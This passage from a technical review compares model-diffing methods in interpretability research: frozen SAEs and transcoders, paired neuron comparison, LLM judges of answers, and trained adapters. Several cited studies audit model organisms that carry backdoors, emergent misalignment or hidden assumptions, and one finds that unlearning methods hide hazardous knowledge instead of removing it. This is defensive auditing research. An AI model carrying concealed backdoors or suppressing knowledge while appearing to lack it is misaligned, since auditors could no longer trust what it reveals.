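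A simpler explanation may account for some of the gap. Activations often share a large constant component, and these SAEs subtract a bias vector before computing their features. Suppose the constant component is $(10, 0, 0)$, and fine-tuning changes an activation from $(10, 1, 0)$ to $(10, 0, 1)$. The raw vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting the constant component leaves $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, which have a similarity of 0. The raw figure is therefore misleadingly high, but the lower SAE figure doesn't prove that fine-tuning made a large or meaningful change. Features also switch on at a threshold, so a small disturbance can turn a feature on or off if it was already close to that threshold. Measuring how much the features change under random disturbances of the same size as the fine-tuning change would help separate these effects.

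To find out which features changed, Chopra calculated the main directions along which the activation differences vary. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance, depending on the task. Chopra then shifted the original model's activations along each direction by one standard deviation and recorded which features switched on or off. Before calculating the directions, Chopra subtracted the average difference. The Activation Difference Lens analyzes that average, so the two methods cover complementary parts of the change.

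A language model sorted the affected features into seven groups using their published descriptions. Chopra reports that safety training affected earlier layers more than the other tasks did, and that every task changed some apparently unrelated features. Those changes could be genuine side effects, or the features could have been so near their thresholds that almost any disturbance would switch them on or off. Reusing the published descriptions takes no extra work, but they were written for the original model, and a feature may respond to different text after fine-tuning.

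### A frozen transcoder on an edited model

A frozen dictionary can also miss a change that none of its features represent. Suppose a dictionary covers only the first two of three dimensions, and fine-tuning adds $(0.3, 0, 1)$ to an activation. The features will show the increase of 0.3, but the increase of 1 in the third dimension will end up in the reconstruction error, which has no description.

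In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) measured this problem after a very small change to a model. They edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. They used MEMIT, which writes a new fact directly into the MLP weights of several early layers. They then built attribution graphs for the same prompt in the original and edited models, using a transcoder trained on the original. The transcoder has 426,000 features, each of which can write to every later layer.

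Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or token embeddings. (It is unrelated to the completeness measure used for the "wait" features.) The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through any error node. On prompts about the edited fact, the typical completeness score fell by about 0.06 and the replacement score by about 0.3. On prompts about other subjects, neither changed much.

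The replacement score falls further because it counts only paths that avoid error nodes at every step. If 95% of the influence avoids error nodes at each of eight steps, 66% avoids them along the whole path. At 89% per step, only 39% does. A transcoder can therefore do almost as well as before at each step but explain much less of the computation from prompt to answer.

Friedman and Song also tried training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations. Training stopped early, after about 180,000 tokens, because the transcoder was not improving, and the replacement score did not recover. This is probably because they trained on general encyclopedia text, while the edit mainly affects prompts about one fact. On nearly all of the training text, the old transcoder already fitted the edited model, so training had almost no error to correct. A crosscoder or adapter trained on the same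 text could fail for the same reason. Even if retraining had worked, it would have changed the features, and their published descriptions might no longer have applied.

Despite the damage, the remaining features can be informative. In the Eiffel Tower example, features for the Louvre and the French Revolution dropped out of the graph, and features for Roman legions, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy appeared. But a feature's appearance alone means little, because features change so easily. Across 500 edits, 94% of the feature nodes in the edited model's graph had been inactive in the original. Friedman and Song therefore kept only features whose change exceeded 99% of the feature changes on prompts about other subjects, which left 14%. They also found a feature, at the place where MEMIT writes, that appeared in 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits, so it seems to be a trace of the editing method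 rather than of any particular fact.

They then forced the selected features on in the original model to see whether it would give the new answer. On 24 edits, the top 5% of features raised the new answer's score by 10.0, compared with 5.9 for an equal number chosen by their influence in a single graph. Comparing models made almost no difference when the aim was to suppress the old answer, whose score fell by 42.4, compared with 41.3 using a single graph. The comparison therefore helped mainly to find what the edit had added, since an ordinary graph of the original model was already enough to find what it had removed.

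Circuit-Diff uses the edit to find where a known fact is represented, so the researcher always knows what changed. Someone auditing an unknown fine-tuning run would have no list of relevant prompts and no obvious set of unaffected prompts for setting the threshold.

### Comparing neurons one by one

Neurons avoid the reconstruction error altogether, because they are parts of the model. Each MLP neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Fine-tuning leaves the neurons in the same order, so every neuron in the fine-tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the base model. If a neuron has activation $a_i$ and output vector $w_i$ before fine-tuning, and $a_i'$ and $w_i'$ afterwards, its change is

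$$a_i' w_i' - a_i w_i = (a_i' - a_i)\,w_i + a_i'\,(w_i' - w_i).$$

The first term comes from a change in how strongly the neuron fires, and the second from a change in what it writes. When both MLPs receive the same input, summing both terms over all the neurons gives exactly the change in computation that a transcoder adapter is meant to approximate.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in this paired way as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program. Their model organisms had backdoors, emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers. To interpret a neuron, they looked at the passages that activate it most, an automatic description, and a readout of what its output vector contributes to the model's answer. They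 used the comparison to find neurons responsible for the trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that start from the weights. They report that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired during pretraining. This fits the evidence for reuse in other narrowly fine-tuned models, but comparing each neuron with its pretrained version is more likely to reveal reuse than new functions. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 2 to 5, and its output vector turns slightly, from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.98, 0.2)$. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.98, so the neuron appears to have kept its function. But its contribution changes by $(2.9, 1.0)$, and the second component is entirely new. If the output vectors of thousands of neurons turned slightly in the same direction, these changes could add up to an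 output that none of the neurons produced before.

Shone and Dunlap also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. Internal comparison can be useful because a model that has lost a fact and one that merely suppresses it can give the same wrong answer to a test question.

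The method needs no training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### Are neurons readable enough?

Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that this matters less if one looks at what a neuron outputs. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

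*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader claim, estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles. Cammarata calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

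The company's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more specific tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out.

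inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether this sparsity holds across 23 open models. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary dense models. Goodfire's test had left one always-active part of each layer untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that part too, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

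These results are compatible because most neurons could have a short, accurate description while the model still uses far too many of them on each token for anyone to read. Model diffing depends on how many neurons fine-tuning changed in a way that affects the output, which neither Goodfire's sparsity test nor the reply measures. That number may be small in a narrow model organism. Broad training such as DeepSeek's distillation probably changed almost every neuron's weights a little. The model Hu and colleagues studied has about 530,000 MLP neurons, whereas one of their adapters describes the change with about 39 active features per token.

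### Asking a language model to compare answers

The comparison that needs the least compute uses only the models' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of models on 1,000 real user prompts. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. The researchers grouped similar differences, had a language model summarise each group as one hypothesis, such as "model A gives more harmful advice", and assigned the hypothesis to whichever model showed the behaviour more often.

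They compared this baseline with an SAE-based method, which passes both models' answers through a third model, the "reader", and looks for SAE features that are active more often on one model's answers. Here too, a language model writes the hypotheses, based on these features. The comparison tests whether reading text through an SAE is better than asking a language model to read it. The result isn't direct evidence about crosscoders, diff-SAEs or adapters, because neither method uses the internals of the two models being compared.

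Another language model judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy is how often the hypothesis then identifies the right model. Earlier work combined the two into one score, which can hide important differences. For example, a behaviour that appears on 4% of prompts and always identifies the right model has the same net advantage, 4 percentage points, as one that appears on 40% of prompts and identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

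On these measures, the two methods did about equally well in all three comparisons. Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract the hypotheses were. The baseline's were consistently more abstract, which often made them easier to use:

| Comparison | Language-model baseline | SAE-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions |
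| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Uses tables to organise information | Uses more of the characters that draw tables |

The low-level description can be useful when a small formatting change matters. For example, the SAE-based method explicitly identified the newer Gemini version's greater use of mathematical notation, which the baseline captured only indirectly. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this with a text search, which also confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. On the Qwen model, only the baseline detected that fine-tuning had cut the average answer from 496 tokens to 68.

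The hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). Both methods could easily have missed a rarer behaviour.

The third comparison shows this limit. Kempf and colleagues used a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is female, and neither method revealed the assumption. Both detected shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. On closer inspection, the researchers found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to these prompts. They suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but did not test this. Better prompts might also have revealed it, but choosing them requires some idea of what to look for.

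The blackbox agents that did much worse than agents with the Activation Difference Lens sent at most 50 prompts of their own. Kempf and colleagues' baseline systematically compared 1,000 pairs of answers, so it would be harder for a method that reads activations to beat.

### What a trained module adds

The approaches require different kinds of access and support different experiments:

| Approach | What a researcher needs | Possible causal test | What it can miss |
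|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen dictionary | Both models and a dictionary for the base model | Steering with old features | Changes for which the dictionary has no feature |
| Paired neurons | Both sets of weights | Restoring a neuron's old weights | Patterns spread over many slightly changed neurons |
| Language model reading answers | Answers from both models | Changing the prompt | Anything the answers don't show |
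| Newly trained module | Both models and suitable training text | Adding or removing features of the change | Changes that are weak or rare in the training text |

Hu and colleagues trained about 1.6 billion adapter parameters on 380 million tokens. By contrast, Friedman and Song ran all their experiments on a single graphics card, and testing the features for one edit typically took less than half an hour. But using a frozen dictionary takes little compute only if someone else has already trained it. Google has released dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family, but an auditor working on another model may have to train one first. That dictionary could be reused for every later fine-tuning of the same base model, whereas an adapter describes only one pair of models.

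Neurons allow the cleanest intervention, because restoring a neuron's old weights exactly undoes part of the fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues could not remove their hesitation features from DeepSeek's model as cleanly. But the features made it manageable to intervene on a habit as broad as hesitation, because the adapter had already grouped changes from many neurons into readable units. A researcher working with neurons would have to assemble such a group by hand or with an agent.

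A new module is also the only one of these options that can learn a direction the base dictionary lacks and still describe it with a few features. A researcher can check whether this matters for a particular pair of models before training anything. The check is to run a frozen SAE on both models' activations and add the difference between the two reconstructions to the base model's activation, in the swapping test used for crosscoders and diff-SAEs. If this closes most of the KL gap at that layer, the existing features already describe most of what matters there. If most of the gap closes only after adding the difference between the two reconstruction errors as well, the existing dictionary is missing something that a diff-SAE or an adapter might be able to describe.
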